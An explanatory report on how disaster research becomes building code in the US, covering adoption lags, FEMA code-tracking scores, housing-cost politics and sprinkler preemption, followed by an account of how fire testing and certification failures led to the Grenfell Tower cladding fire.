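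By September 2008 the ICC had approved 23 changes for its 2009 codes. One required exit stairways to be 50% wider in new buildings with sprinklers, according to NIST's *Changes to ICC Building and Fire Codes*. ICC members voted two months before NIST finished its report on the third building to collapse, World Trade Center 7. They approved 17 more changes in May 2010 for the 2012 codes. States and cities could still choose which provisions to adopt, but they generally adopt most of them, according to FacilitiesNet's *ICC Approves New Code Changes*.

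A stairway rule is easy to write into a code because an official can count the stairways on a drawing. Another of the 30 recommendations was to prevent progressive collapse, in which the failure of one part spreads until much of the building comes down. No simple count or measurement can show whether a building is safe from this, and the recommendation called for new consensus standards, design methods and tools (NIST, 2011). ASCE published a standard on the subject in 2023, according to NIST's *Impacts & Recommendations*. That was 18 years after the recommendation, while the extra stairway took two years. The same agency backed both recommendations, which came from the same investigation, so the difference is mostly due to how much engineering remained to be done.

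### The four cases side by side

| Stage | National earthquake rules | Tornado loads | Welded steel frames | Tall buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | San Fernando, 1971 | Joplin, May 2011 | Northridge, January 1994 | World Trade Center, September 2001 |
| Research results | ATC-3, 1978 | NIST report, 2014 | Interim guidelines, 1995; final guidelines, 2000 | NIST recommendations, 2005 |
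| Guidance or standard | First NEHRP Provisions, 1985 | ASCE 7-22, December 2021 | AISC standard, 1997; supplements, 1999 and 2000 | Collapse standard, 2023; stairway rule went straight into the code |
| Model code | 2000 IBC | 2024 IBC | Old joint deleted from the UBC, September 1994; new rules in the 2000 IBC | 2007 supplement; 2009 and 2012 editions |
| Adoption | California waited for the 2006 IBC | Usually three to ten years | Los Angeles sought its own rule in August 1994 | Varies by state and city |
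| Disaster to model code | 29 years | About 12 years | 8 months to delete the joint, 6 years for the new rules | 6 to 11 years |

No single stage was the slowest in all four cases. The earthquake rules spent longest between the first Provisions and a national code. For the tornado rules, the standard took longest, although adoption may take even longer in some states.

An average of these figures would mean little, because the four cases are not a representative sample. Each followed a famous disaster, had federal funding and ended in a rule. A finding that a committee rejected, or that nobody proposed, has no such timeline. The typical finding probably takes longer to become a rule than these did, and many never do.

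### A simple model of the delay

The stages can be added up:

Total lag = research + wait for the next standard + wait for the next code + adoption lag

The two middle terms depend partly on luck. If a committee accepts new topics only at the start of each cycle, a finding can wait anywhere from a day to almost a full cycle, depending on when it arrives. If every arrival date is equally likely, the average wait before the committee starts work is half a cycle.

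ASCE 7 now has a six-year cycle, with editions in 2010, 2016 and 2022 and the next due in 2028. The IBC has a three-year cycle. Assume that the research takes three years, that each committee needs one full cycle to do its work, and that a state adopts the new code after five years:

Research: 3 years

Standard: 3 years' average wait + 6 years' work = 9 years

Code: 1.5 years' average wait + 3 years' work = 4.5 years

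Adoption: 5 years

Total: 3 + 9 + 4.5 + 5 = 21.5 years

The total falls to 17 years with perfect timing at both committees and rises to 26 with the worst. Two equally good findings could therefore become law nine years apart purely because of when they arrived.

The tornado loads took somewhat less time than the model predicts. The standard came out between seven and eight years after the NIST report instead of nine, because work on the new chapter began at once instead of waiting for a cycle to open. The code followed about two years later instead of 4.5, because ASCE 7-22 came out in time for the 2024 IBC. With an adoption gap of three to ten years, the total time from the tornado to state law is about 15 to 23 years.

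The model also assumes that every proposal passes the first time. If a proposal has an even chance of passing in each cycle, it needs two attempts on average, which adds three years for the IBC. Even well-supported proposals can need more than one attempt. In September 2024, ten years after the Joplin report, NIST's list of remaining tasks included revising a proposal and resubmitting it to the IBC.

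Shorter cycles help when the research is ready. AISC's 1992 and 1997 standards were five years apart, so a new result would have waited two and a half years on average for the next one. With supplements about every 21 months, the average wait fell to less than a year. A shorter cycle would have helped much less with the tornado loads, because for years there was no map to vote on. Moving quickly is also risky. The welded joint was added to the UBC based on tests that had already shown some bad failures, and Hamburger says the profession has since become much more careful about adding new systems to the code.

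### Why protection arrives long after the law

A newly adopted code mostly applies to buildings that do not exist yet. The Los Angeles ordinance of 1994 would have applied only to new buildings that did not yet have a permit. The city's building department estimated that another 900 steel-framed buildings could suffer damage in the next major earthquake, and the ordinance would not have required any changes to them.

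After a state adopts a code, how quickly protection spreads depends on how quickly new buildings replace old ones. If a county has 50 large schools and replaces one each year, each school lasts 50 years, the design life that NIST assumed for its tornado maps. If the state adopts the tornado loads in 2034, ten years after the model code, half the schools would meet them by 2059 and all of them by 2084, 73 years after Joplin. Real schools often stand longer than 50 years, which would make these dates even later.

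In this example, the county builds ten schools between 2024 and 2034, after the model code contains the tornado loads but before the state requires them. They are the newest of the unprotected schools, so the county will replace them last. The ten-year legislative delay therefore leaves a fifth of the county's schools without the protection for half a century.

The alternative is to strengthen existing buildings, or retrofit them. For the welded steel frames, Hamburger estimated the cost in 2000 at $10 to $30 or more per square foot, compared with $70 to $125 for the shell of a new steel building. Inspecting a single joint could cost over $1,000 because workers first had to remove ceilings and fireproofing, and a large building may have several thousand joints. Strong earthquakes are rare at any one site, so the losses an owner could expect to avoid seldom covered the cost of retrofitting.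 Retrofitting was cheapest when a tenant moved out and the owner was going to renovate anyway.

The danger was also less urgent than the cracks had suggested. By 2000, no welded steel frame in the United States had collapsed in an earthquake, although research showed that the older ones carried a higher risk than engineers would accept in a new building. Thousands of buildings with these older frames were standing across the country, including many of the tallest office towers. Unless a local ordinance required an upgrade, each owner decided whether to make one. Owners may well have been right not to pay for upgrades, but tenants and passers-by also bear the risk and had no say in the decision.

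Some codes do apply to existing buildings. After the Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island in 2003, the National Fire Protection Association changed its model codes to require sprinklers in existing nightclubs for more than 100 people and in all new ones. The change appeared in the 2006 editions, three years after the fire. Where a government adopted it, existing nightclubs of that size had to have sprinklers even if they were never rebuilt.

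## Why some places adopt building codes and others do not

FEMA tracks the share of jurisdictions facing natural hazards that have up-to-date building codes. That share fell sharply in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly because FEMA changed its test. FEMA's *Building Code Adoption Tracking* reports that in the first quarter, which ended in December 2024, 35% of these jurisdictions had up-to-date codes, covering 55% of the population, or 183.3 million people. Two quarters later the shares were 21% and 38%, according to *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released* (2025), a notice from the Association of State Floodplain Managers (ASFPM).

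To pass, a jurisdiction must have adopted one of the two latest editions of both the IBC and the International Residential Code (IRC), the ICC's model code for houses, and must not have weakened any rule about a hazard it faces. FEMA accepted the 2018 editions or later in its *2023 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2023). By June 2025, it accepted only the 2021 and 2024 editions, according to its *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2025).

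In FEMA's *2024 Building Code Adoption Tracking* (2024), a set of regional fact sheets, 98.7% of New York's jurisdictions passed. In FEMA's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking* (2025) none did, although the state had the same 2018 codes in force. Puerto Rico went from 100% to zero. Nebraska, also on unchanged 2018 codes, dropped from 94.8% to 7.0%. A rough count shows how much these three places matter:

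National fall: 14% of about 22,000 jurisdictions = about 3,080

New York: 98.7% of 1,436 = about 1,417

Puerto Rico: 100% of 78 = 78

Nebraska: 87.8% of 199 = about 175

Total for the three: about 1,670

So more than half of the fall came from three places that had not changed their codes. Other states on 2018 codes, such as Georgia with its 364 jurisdictions, probably account for much of the rest. Under the old test, the national share had risen slightly, from 32% in the second quarter of 2024 to 33% in the fourth. FEMA had tightened the test before, too. In July 2021, it told local officials that it would soon stop counting the 2015 codes (FEMA, 2021).

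The 21% figure is already out of date. New York's code council approved new rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 31 December, according to a town notice, Harrison, New York's *New Code Effective 12/31/2025* (2025). If those rules keep the model codes' hazard protections, New York alone would add about six points to the national share. The share may drop again when FEMA starts counting the 2027 editions, which NAHB expected the ICC to publish between September 2026 and February 2027. Florida and Louisiana were on 2021 codes in mid-2025 and would not count under the new test unless they update. Counting editions directly is no easier because not all jurisdictions report what they have adopted, according to the International Code Council's *International Codes-Adoption by State* (2026), a chart for April 2026.

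FEMA's test is also all or nothing. Virginia had adopted the 2021 editions of both codes, yet FEMA scored it at 0% because the state lets builders use a simplified method of bracing walls on houses up to 80 feet long, instead of 60, and with somewhat taller roofs. Insurance Journal's *Virginia, New Jersey Get High Marks in Building Code Report* (2012) reported that the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), which insurers fund, had given Virginia 95 points out of 100, tied with Florida for the highest score. The two ratings are 13 years apart and measure different things, but FEMA's zero does not mean that Virginia has no working code. FEMA cautions that a community built to the 2015 codes is not suddenly underprepared. Its figures are much better for comparing states in the same year than for following a trend.

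### Who has the power to decide

Some states write one code and make every town enforce it. Others practise home rule, which leaves local affairs to cities and counties, and let each one choose a building code or have none. Six western states make a useful comparison because all of them had adopted the 2021 IBC in some form by February 2024. They differed in who had to follow it, as FEMA describes:

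| State | Who had to follow the 2021 IBC | Jurisdictions passing FEMA's test |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | Everyone | 97.9% |
| Utah | Everyone | 87.6% |
| North Dakota | Jurisdictions that opted in | 47.1% |
| South Dakota | Places without a local code; others could keep an older one | 22.9% |
| Wyoming | State reviews plans only for some types of building; no statewide house code | 22.2% |
| Colorado | State buildings, public schools and a few other types | 19.9% |

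Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because under a statewide code a single decision can determine whether nearly every jurisdiction passes. When Montana adopts a code, every jurisdiction in the state passes at once, whether or not anyone in a given town wanted it. In Louisiana, which requires current codes everywhere, FEMA passed 98.4% of jurisdictions. But in June 2025 FEMA scored Georgia, Kentucky and North Carolina at 0% because the statewide code was out of date or weakened. States that leave the choice to towns tend to have low scores but rarely zero, with 18.8% in Texas, 15.0% in Delaware and 10.3% in Arizona.

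A state code loses most of its effect when local governments can opt out of it. Mississippi and Tennessee both allowed this, and only 1.1% and 0.6% of their jurisdictions, respectively, passed. Under Alabama's law, a town that had no residential code on 10 March 2010 may adopt only the state's version, which is based on the 2015 IRC, so it cannot choose a newer one.

Illinois has tried a middle course. Until 2025, its towns could adopt any model code, and only 20.7% of jurisdictions passed FEMA's test. A state law now requires towns that enforce a code to make it as strict as one of the three latest editions. FEMA accepts only two of those editions, so a town can comply with the state law and still fail FEMA's test.

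These comparisons are observational, and people in states that choose a mandatory code may already have wanted strict rules. But the gaps between neighbours are so large that the legal structure must explain a good part of them.

### How much the danger matters

Adoption varies with the hazard. In early fiscal 2025, 74% of jurisdictions at high risk from hurricane winds had rules that FEMA considered adequate for that hazard, compared with 63% for earthquakes, 45% for floods and 29% for tornadoes. A hurricane threatens a whole coastline, and people there can expect another one. Residents of tornado-prone counties have less reason to pay for protection because a tornado will miss most buildings in even the most exposed county.

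States also edit the model code according to how serious they think a hazard is. California has tightened the earthquake rules for its hospitals and schools, and Utah requires engineers to use more cautious figures for a building's weight. Kentucky and Indiana put some counties in a lower earthquake category than the model code does, and Arkansas lets many factories and public works use lower estimates of shaking. Kentucky and Arkansas are close to the New Madrid faults, where the largest earthquakes were in 1811 and 1812. Californians have experienced large earthquakes in their own lifetimes, which probably influences legislators more than hazard maps do.

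Still, Louisiana's and Mississippi's scores are almost 100 points apart, although both states are on the same coast and get hurricanes. North Carolina also gets hurricanes, but it shrank the zone in which builders must protect windows from flying debris.

Greater danger has, if anything, brought more resistance to storm shelter requirements. The shelter rule in Section 423 applies only in the 250 mph wind zone, so nobody outside that zone has to pay for shelters or has a reason to oppose the rule. Wisconsin, Ohio and Michigan deleted the requirement. Oklahoma, where tornadoes are common, kept it but raised the threshold from schools with 50 or more occupants to those with more than 200.

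### Housing costs

Builders object mainly that codes raise the price of a house. Buddy Hughes, testifying to Congress for the National Association of Home Builders, cited an estimate by the association's subsidiary, Home Innovation Research Labs, that the 2021 International Residential Code could add up to $5,700 to the price of an average new house compared with the 2018 edition, before counting any energy rules. Even a much smaller increase matters to a buyer who can barely get a mortgage, and politicians in expensive states have started to act on this concern.

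Hawaii had one of the fastest adoption rules in the country. A new ICC edition automatically became the state code if the state did nothing for two years after its publication. The 2021 IBC became the code this way in October 2022, without amendments. Two years later, the governor suspended the law in a proclamation on affordable housing. Counties can now stay on the previous code, and that option weakened some hurricane protections. FEMA scores Hawaii at zero.

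California went further in June 2025, even though 98.6% of its jurisdictions passed FEMA's test that month. Assembly Bill 130 bars the state and its local governments from adopting most new residential building standards between October 2025 and June 2031, with exceptions for emergencies and some wildfire protections, among others. Supporters argued that frequent changes raise housing costs and would complicate rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The state had already prepared a new code based on the 2024 model editions, which took effect in January 2026, so it will probably miss mainly the residential changes in the 2027 editions.

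Both states had strong codes, serious hazards and systems built for regular updates, but housing costs outweighed all three. Central control made it easy to block changes, because one California bill stopped hundreds of cities from amending their own rules.

### Why most states rejected home sprinklers

Since 2009 the International Residential Code (IRC) has required automatic fire sprinklers in new one- and two-family houses. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, only California and Maryland require them statewide. Twenty-nine states forbid their local governments to require sprinklers. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher government's law overrides a lower one's, and it is also an issue in the disputes over state AI laws.

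The sprinkler rule was easy to remove because it has its own section, whereas a legislator who wanted to weaken the R factor in the earthquake formula would need an engineer's help to find it. Sprinklers, like storm shelters, are also a visible item on a builder's bill. Virginia adopted the 2009 IRC without the sprinkler provisions. Nebraska's legislature adopted nearly all of the 2018 edition "except section R313," the sprinkler section, according to Nebraska Revised Statutes' *State building code; adopted; amendments* (2020). New Jersey also deleted the requirement, while Maryland took steps to keep it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *IBHS Rates the States* (2013).

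Even Cato, which has no sympathy for the rule, says it was defeated partly because trade associations opposed it. NAHB gives its members a toolkit for each new edition, with cost analyses and recommended amendments to take to state and local officials. Nobody organises home buyers in this way. ASFPM cites a Pew survey in which 77% of adults favoured stricter codes in areas at high risk of extreme weather, but few of them are likely to attend a code hearing.

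The builders also had a decent argument. Cato cites a 2023 doctoral study by Felix Zemel, which found that requiring sprinklers in all new one- and two-family houses in Massachusetts would cost more than it was worth. That is a good reason for a state not to require them everywhere, but a much weaker reason to forbid a town from requiring them, since a town with few hydrants and a distant fire station could reasonably decide they are worth the cost.

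### Staff and time

Adopting a code also takes staff, and enforcing it takes more. Small places have fewer staff, and the jurisdictions that pass FEMA's test tend to be larger than those that fail. In Iowa, 13.3% of jurisdictions pass, and they contain 39.7% of the state's people. New Mexico is an exception, where 55.7% of jurisdictions pass but contain only 36.5% of the people.

Maine has adopted the 2021 codes but requires only places with at least 4,000 people to enforce them, and FEMA still scores the state at 100%. The score is therefore weak evidence that anyone inspects houses in rural Maine. Enforcement can matter more than which edition a place adopts. *Building Resilience*, a report for Congress (Horn and Lee, 2023), notes that South Florida had one of the strongest codes in the country when Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992. Analysts attributed a quarter of the $16 billion in insured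 losses to Dade County's failure to enforce that code.

A state that is willing to update its building codes can still take years to do so, even without opposition. Pennsylvania began reviewing the 2021 codes in October 2021. Its advisory council approved a final report in September 2024, and the codes were due to take effect in July 2025. The state then postponed them to January 2026 because another commission had not finished its review. These dates come from *Major Changes to Pennsylvania Building Codes Affect Municipal Code Officials*, a guide by the law firm Gawthrop Greenwood. By the time the codes took effect, they were five years old and the ICC had published the 2024 editions.

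North Carolina's delay is harder to explain by paperwork alone. The state adopted the 2021 codes with a start date of July 2025, then postponed them until a year after the state fire marshal certifies that certain legal and publishing requirements have been met. Until then, builders follow rules based on the 2015 editions.

### Federal money and insurers' grades

The federal government has little direct control over building codes, so it mostly attaches conditions to its money. The most effective condition may have been Executive Order 12699, issued in 1990, which required approved earthquake standards in new buildings that federal agencies own, assist or regulate. Assistance includes loans and mortgage insurance, so the order reached many private buildings. NEHRP's *SeismicWaves* (2009) credits this reach with getting earthquake rules into the nation's model codes "for the first time." That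 is an overstatement, because the western model code had contained such rules for decades. The newsletter is also praising a federal agency that helped prepare the order. The claim is more plausible for the southern and eastern codes. Builders whose customers relied on federally insured mortgages had a strong reason to want a local code that satisfied the order.

Federal disaster aid currently weakens a state's incentive to adopt strong codes. The federal government normally pays at least 75% of the cost of repairing public buildings after a major disaster, so a state with weak codes passes most of that cost to taxpayers elsewhere. A bill before Congress, the FEMA Act, would tie the federal share to a state's own preparations. *Statement for the Record* (2026), by BuildStrong America, a coalition that supports the bill, says the share could rise to 85% for states that take steps such as adopting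 and enforcing one of the two latest editions of a model code. It could fall to 65% for states that neglect their mitigation funding, insurance or emergency staff. On $100 million of damage, a state would pay $15 million with an 85% federal share, $25 million with 75% and $35 million with 65%.

A state would not get the lower rate just for having an old code. It could also earn a better rate in other ways, such as setting up a disaster fund, so the bill might change fewer codes than its supporters hope. A House committee approved the bill 57 to 3, but as of July 2026 the full House had not voted.

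Federal grants can also encourage states to adopt codes. FEMA's main programme for preventing disaster losses, BRIC, sets aside money for adopting and enforcing them. In spring 2025 the agency cancelled earlier awards. It reopened the programme in March 2026 with $1 billion, including $81 million for codes, according to the International Code Council's *FEMA Resumes the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) Grant Program* (2026). No state can get more than $1 million of the code money. That would pay for some training and a few inspectors, but a state can hardly plan a permanent department around a grant that was unavailable for a year.

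Conditions like these also give lobbyists a reason to fight over which code editions qualify. A federal rule that allowed either of the two latest editions expired in 2023, and FEMA planned to accept only the newest. NAHB's *Take Action Now to Ensure Choices in Building Code Adoption* (2023) urged members to ask Congress to restore the two-edition rule. A single-edition rule would have made far more places ineligible, including some that had recently updated their codes.

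The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which supplies risk data to insurers, grades communities on their building codes and how well they enforce them, and insurers can offer discounts where the grade is good. One ISO national assessment covered 20,800 communities with 87% of the population, according to BD+C's *ISO releases national assessment and state-by-state building codes evaluation*. IBHS publishes a separate rating of coastal states' wind protection, which it says is not for setting premiums (IBHS's *Rating the States* (2024)), so that rating works through publicity. Discounts are limited as an incentive because they go to the owner over many years, while the builder faces the cost at once and decides whether to lobby against the code.

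*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a rating schedule for AI agents modelled on the one that ISO uses for fire protection. It also recommends letting insurers use performance evaluations to set prices, because AI changes too quickly for past losses to be a good guide. Insurers of AI agents would have to rely on the tests much more than home insurers rely on their grades, which they can check against decades of storm and fire claims.

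### Whether newer codes are worth the cost

Supporters of adoption usually cite NIBS, which estimated that adopting the latest codes saves $11 for every dollar spent. Horn and Lee report that NIBS put the added construction cost of the 2015 codes at about 1% compared with 1990 standards. Cato counters with a survey of trade association members in which code changes since 2012 alone made up 11% of the cost of a new apartment building. Each source has an interest in its answer, and the two cost figures also measure different things. NIBS studied protection against natural hazards, while the survey covered code changes in general, a growing share of which are energy rules.

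NIBS's benefit-cost ratio compares modern codes with those of 1990, but a state on the 2018 codes has to decide whether to move to the 2021 or 2024 edition. Suppose the changes since 1990 cost $4,000 per house and save $44,000, a ratio of 11 to 1. If the newest edition accounts for $1,000 of the cost and only $500 of the savings, adopting it loses money, even though the changes as a whole save far more than they cost.

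The home builders claim that something like this has happened. NAHB's *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* says that many of the biggest gains in how well houses withstand hazards came in the 2003 to 2012 editions, including stronger wall bracing and better connections between roof and wall. Hurricane Ian in 2022 provides some support for this. Researchers found little visible structural damage to houses built to Florida's 2002 code or later, so a 20-year-old code was already preventing most such damage. But the claim is only about houses, and the IBC did not require schools and hospitals to be designed for tornado loads until its 2024 edition. A state that stops at the 2018 edition does not get that requirement.

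A FEMA study estimated that the IBC and IRC avoid $1.6 billion a year in losses from earthquakes, floods and hurricanes. It covered 18.1 million buildings, so the saving is about $88 per building per year, or $4,400 over 50 years. That is less than the maximum cost of $5,700 for a single new edition, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. Some of the buildings were in places without the codes, so the saving per protected building must be higher, and the $5,700 includes rules that have nothing to do with natural hazards. Most importantly, the savings are concentrated in dangerous places, and may be many times the average for a house on the Gulf coast but almost nothing for one in a low-risk inland county.

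NAHB is therefore probably right that some inland places would gain little from adopting every new edition unchanged. But that argument doesn't support North Carolina's weaker hurricane rules or Kentucky's weaker earthquake rules, because those states do face these hazards.

Cato's better criticism is that code changes get little scrutiny. The ICC asks proponents to estimate how much a change would add to construction costs, but not to put a value on its benefits. One recent proposal, for video communication in lifts, was estimated to add no cost in one code and up to $5,000 per lift in another. In the 2019 cycle, about 2,300 officials cast nearly 370,000 votes, or roughly 160 each, on far more subjects than any one person could know well. Elected politicians then adopt the result, and both they and the ICC can shift responsibility for it, the politicians to the experts who wrote it and the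 ICC to the governments that voted for it.

Cato proposes that the ICC hire economists and publish new editions no more than once every six years. Under the simple delay model used earlier, a six-year cycle would add about 4.5 years to the time a finding takes to enter the code. This would have little effect on many states, since they already skip editions, and Pennsylvania took five years to adopt one. The delay would matter most for places that adopt new editions quickly, and for findings like the tornado loads that had already waited a decade.

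Cato also argues that expensive rules can reduce safety by keeping people in older buildings. NAHB's *Market-Driven Solutions Will Keep Homes Resilient and Affordable* (2021) reports that 130 million of the country's 137 million homes were built before 2010, and asks Congress to fund upgrades to those homes instead. The numbers are a fair reason to pay for retrofits, but each year of weaker rules adds more houses that will have to be retrofitted later.

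### Whether people would protect their homes anyway

Adopting a building code would matter much less than this argument assumes if owners would buy the same protection voluntarily. Alabama offers some evidence that they might. It has no full statewide building code, but it gives homeowners up to $10,000 to strengthen their houses to FORTIFIED, a voluntary standard that IBHS developed. BuildStrong America reports that more than 95% of over 17,000 FORTIFIED homes in coastal Alabama had little or no damage in Hurricane Sally in 2020. But this figure has no comparison group. Owners who apply for such a grant may look after their houses better in other ways, and many ordinary houses also survived the storm.

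Wildfire provides a stronger test. *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) compares homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire. These homes face nearly the same flames, so differences in survival are likely to come from their construction. California began requiring fire-resistant construction in its most dangerous areas in the 1990s and tightened the rules in 2008. A house built there in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of about 40%.

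In parts of California outside the rules, and in other states that had no wildfire code, the economists found that newer houses burned about as often as old ones, even though builders could buy the same roofs and vents and owners knew about wildfires. This suggests that better materials alone do not explain why newer houses were safer where the rules applied. The rules also helped the neighbours, because a house that does not catch fire cannot pass the fire to the one beside it. A buyer choosing a roof has little reason to pay for that benefit, which may be part of why so few did so voluntarily.

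## How fire tests failed to keep dangerous cladding off buildings

In England the national government writes the building regulations, and no town can opt out. In 2001 it paid for a fire test that showed how dangerous one type of cladding panel could be on a tall building, but it did not publish the result or change its guidance. In June 2017 panels of this type spread a kitchen fire over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and 72 people died. It was the worst residential fire in the UK since the Second World War, according to Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024).

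After hearing evidence for 312 days, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) blamed decades of failure by government and the construction industry. Four things went wrong, and each could have happened without the others. The government did not publish an alarming test result. The small-scale tests behind its guidance did not represent a real wall. The bodies that tested and certified products depended financially on the clients whose products they assessed. Nobody enforced an existing legal requirement that the cladding violated.

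### Two ways to get a wall approved

Grenfell Tower was a concrete building, largely impervious to fire until its refurbishment between 2012 and 2016, when contractors covered it with insulation and panels of aluminium composite material (ACM). A typical ACM panel looks like solid metal but has 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns, between two aluminium sheets each about half a millimetre thick. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that these panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast.

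The law required, in a single sentence, that external walls adequately resist the spread of fire, given the building's height, use and position. In 1985 the government had cut the building regulations from 306 pages to 25 and moved the technical detail into guidance, which it expected to update more often. The fire guidance, Approved Document B, was not compulsory, but following it counted as evidence of compliance, and many people in the industry treated it as the law. For walls over 18 metres high, it offered two main routes to approval.

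The simpler route was to choose a panel with the right classification. The British one, Class 0, usually came from two small laboratory tests. One measures how much heat a sample 22.5 cm square gives off when its front is heated. The other measures how far flames travel along the surface. Both were mainly for room linings. An ACM panel could do well because its aluminium skin shields the plastic inside, which may melt and flow away instead of catching fire. If the skin holds, the heat test does not reveal the plastic.

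Class 0 therefore described how a surface behaved in a small test, but people took it to mean that the whole panel would not burn. Even fire investigators at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the government's own laboratory until it became a commercial organisation in 1997, seem to have made this mistake. (AI evaluations raise a similar question about how far a test resembles real use.)

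The other route was to set fire to a full-size mock-up. In this test, now British Standard 8414, the laboratory builds two walls at right angles, at least eight metres high, and burns a stack of timber in an opening at the base to imitate flames coming out of the window of a burning room. The wall fails if, within 15 minutes of the fire reaching the lower sensors, a sensor five metres above the opening rises more than 600°C above its starting temperature and stays there for 30 seconds. Nobody could tell the inquiry exactly where these limits came from, and its impression was that they had emerged from discussion, without specific data or calculations.

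The large test is much more realistic, but its result covers only the wall the laboratory built. A wall with a different panel, fixing or air gap may burn differently. The company that pays for the test decides what goes into the wall, so it can choose an unusually safe design and then advertise one component as if it had passed alone. The test also sets no limit on falling debris, so a wall can pass even if pieces of it drop to the ground.

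### The test that nobody published

The government had plenty of warning that Class 0 was a poor guide. In 1991 a fire at ground level climbed the new cladding of Knowsley Heights, a tower near Liverpool, and burned its Class 0 panels. The press office of the department responsible for building regulations asked officials to "play down the issue of the fire." Three years later a BRE scientist, Raymond Connolly, tested ten cladding systems on a four-storey rig. Eight of them used a Class 0 plastic sheet, and in nearly all of those the fire spread extensively, often to the top. He concluded that small tests alone did not adequately measure the danger.

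In 1999 a resident died in a cladding fire at Garnock Court, a block of flats in Scotland. A committee of MPs then recommended that all external cladding either be entirely non-combustible or pass the large test. The department kept Class 0 and made the large test an optional alternative, but also paid BRE for more research.

That research included the 2001 test of ACM, in which the wall exceeded the temperature limit within three minutes. Molten aluminium began to drip from the front, and after five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig. Staff put out the timber fire and stopped the test before six minutes had passed.

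Sarah Colwell, who led the project, watched the test and was shocked. She and her supervisor understood that these panels were not suitable for tall buildings, but BRE left this out of its September 2002 report to the department. BRE called the product an "aluminium sheet" and noted that it had achieved Class 0 but had been one of the worst performers in some of the other tests. It added that the matter might require further consideration.

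BRE thought the department should decide what the results meant. Anthony Burd, the department's principal fire safety professional, knew that the panels had produced a very fierce, fast fire, but he seems to have thought BRE should explain its significance. So BRE understood the danger but could not change the guidance, and the department, which could, was waiting for someone to explain how serious the danger was. There is no evidence that the department warned the industry or counted the buildings with these panels.

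In the same programme, BRE also put 11 products sold as Class 0 through the two small tests, and only four achieved the rating. Either manufacturers were making false claims or the tests gave inconsistent results. Neither BRE nor the department told the manufacturers of the other seven, and nobody reported the cases to trading standards officers, who police false claims about products.

The inquiry thought officials had shelved the test results and then forgotten them. It found no evidence that they had deliberately ignored a danger they understood. In June 2017 two people who had worked on the programme attended a meeting to advise the government on Grenfell's cladding, and neither mentioned the tests. The results became public only after the inquiry had begun investigating.

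Publishing the results would have cost little and given architects, insurers and fire brigades a reason to refuse the panels. But it might not have been enough. Connolly's report came out in 1994, and the MPs' report was public too. Brian Martin, who worked on the fire guidance for most of the two decades before Grenfell, told the inquiry he had never seen Connolly's report. A particular person also needs to be responsible for reading published results and responding to them.

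### Why the guidance did not change

The English department could have corrected the guidance without years of research. It could have deleted Class 0 from a single diagram in Approved Document B, and by 2002 it had test evidence for doing so. After the Northridge earthquake, American code officials removed a suspect steel joint from the code in eight months without knowing why it had failed.

One reason the government did not act on the MPs' proposal is that the minister never got a full account of it. The written advice to Nick Raynsford, then the construction minister, described none of the committee's recommendations as substantial. It mentioned the large test but left out the MPs' view that cladding should be entirely non-combustible unless it passed that test. But the MPs had also said that most existing cladding did not seem to pose a serious threat, which gave officials a reasonable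 excuse for waiting in 2000, though a much weaker one after the ACM test.

A stricter rule would also have hurt manufacturers. European countries were adopting a common set of fire classes, and the department had to decide which one should match Class 0. It hired Warringtonfire, a testing company, to compare the two systems, and industry paid half the cost. Of 35 products that met Class 0, ten were rated A1 or A2 under the European system, the classes for materials that burn very little. Another 21 were rated B, and the other four were rated lower.

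Choosing A2 would have excluded 25 of the 35 products. Warringtonfire warned that this would severely restrict the choice of materials. The department chose B and kept Class 0 as an alternative, so a panel that failed the European tests could still be used on a tall building if it passed the British ones. The inquiry notes that the industry would probably have resisted A2 and suffered losses from it.

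The department had another opportunity to act after a 2009 fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people. The coroner asked for clearer guidance. The inquiry found that the government was by then so keen to cut regulation that the department delayed or disregarded even matters of safety. By 2016 the department was well aware of the risks of combustible cladding, but it still did not act.

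### Testers who depended on their clients

Arconic sold the panels used on Grenfell Tower in two forms. Builders could rivet them flat to the wall or hang them as cassettes, with the edges folded back to make a shallow box. By 2005, Arconic's own tests had shown that the cassettes burned much worse. But it gave only the riveted result to the British Board of Agrément, which assesses building products, when it sought a certificate for the British market. At the inquiry, a lawyer asked Claude Schmidt, the head of Arconic's French subsidiary, whether this was a misleading half truth. "Yes, you can see it like that," he replied, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 24*. The refurbishment team relied on the certificate and installed cassettes.

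Celotex made most of the tower's insulation, a plastic foam. In 2014 it put the foam through the large test in a wall with fire-resistant boards in critical places, but the test report did not mention the boards. Celotex then obtained a certificate from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), a membership body for council inspectors. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two the cladding products* reports that the certificate wrongly described the foam as a material of limited combustibility and that Celotex did not ask for a correction. Celotex says that the staff involved have left and that, after the fire, the wall passed a repeat test without the extra boards. But the tested wall had cement-based panels instead of ACM, so even an honest pass would not have covered the wall at Grenfell.

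A third company, Kingspan, advertised its insulation for tall buildings based on a single large test from 2005, although it changed the product in 2006. The inquiry concluded that Arconic deliberately concealed the danger of its panels and that Celotex and Kingspan misled the market. Arconic denies misleading anyone. These are findings of fact, as the inquiry had no power to decide legal liability.

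These methods worked because the certifiers did not ask hard questions. Manufacturers pay the BBA for its certificates, and the inquiry found that it had failed to manage the conflict between keeping customers and examining their products rigorously. It also found that LABC had not taken basic steps to ensure its certificates were accurate. The inquiry criticized BRE most harshly, finding it complicit in the Celotex test. At the time of the fire, BRE was the only British laboratory accredited to run the large test, so it did not face the usual threat of losing customers to a rival, yet it still accommodated them. More competition between laboratories would probably not have made them stricter.

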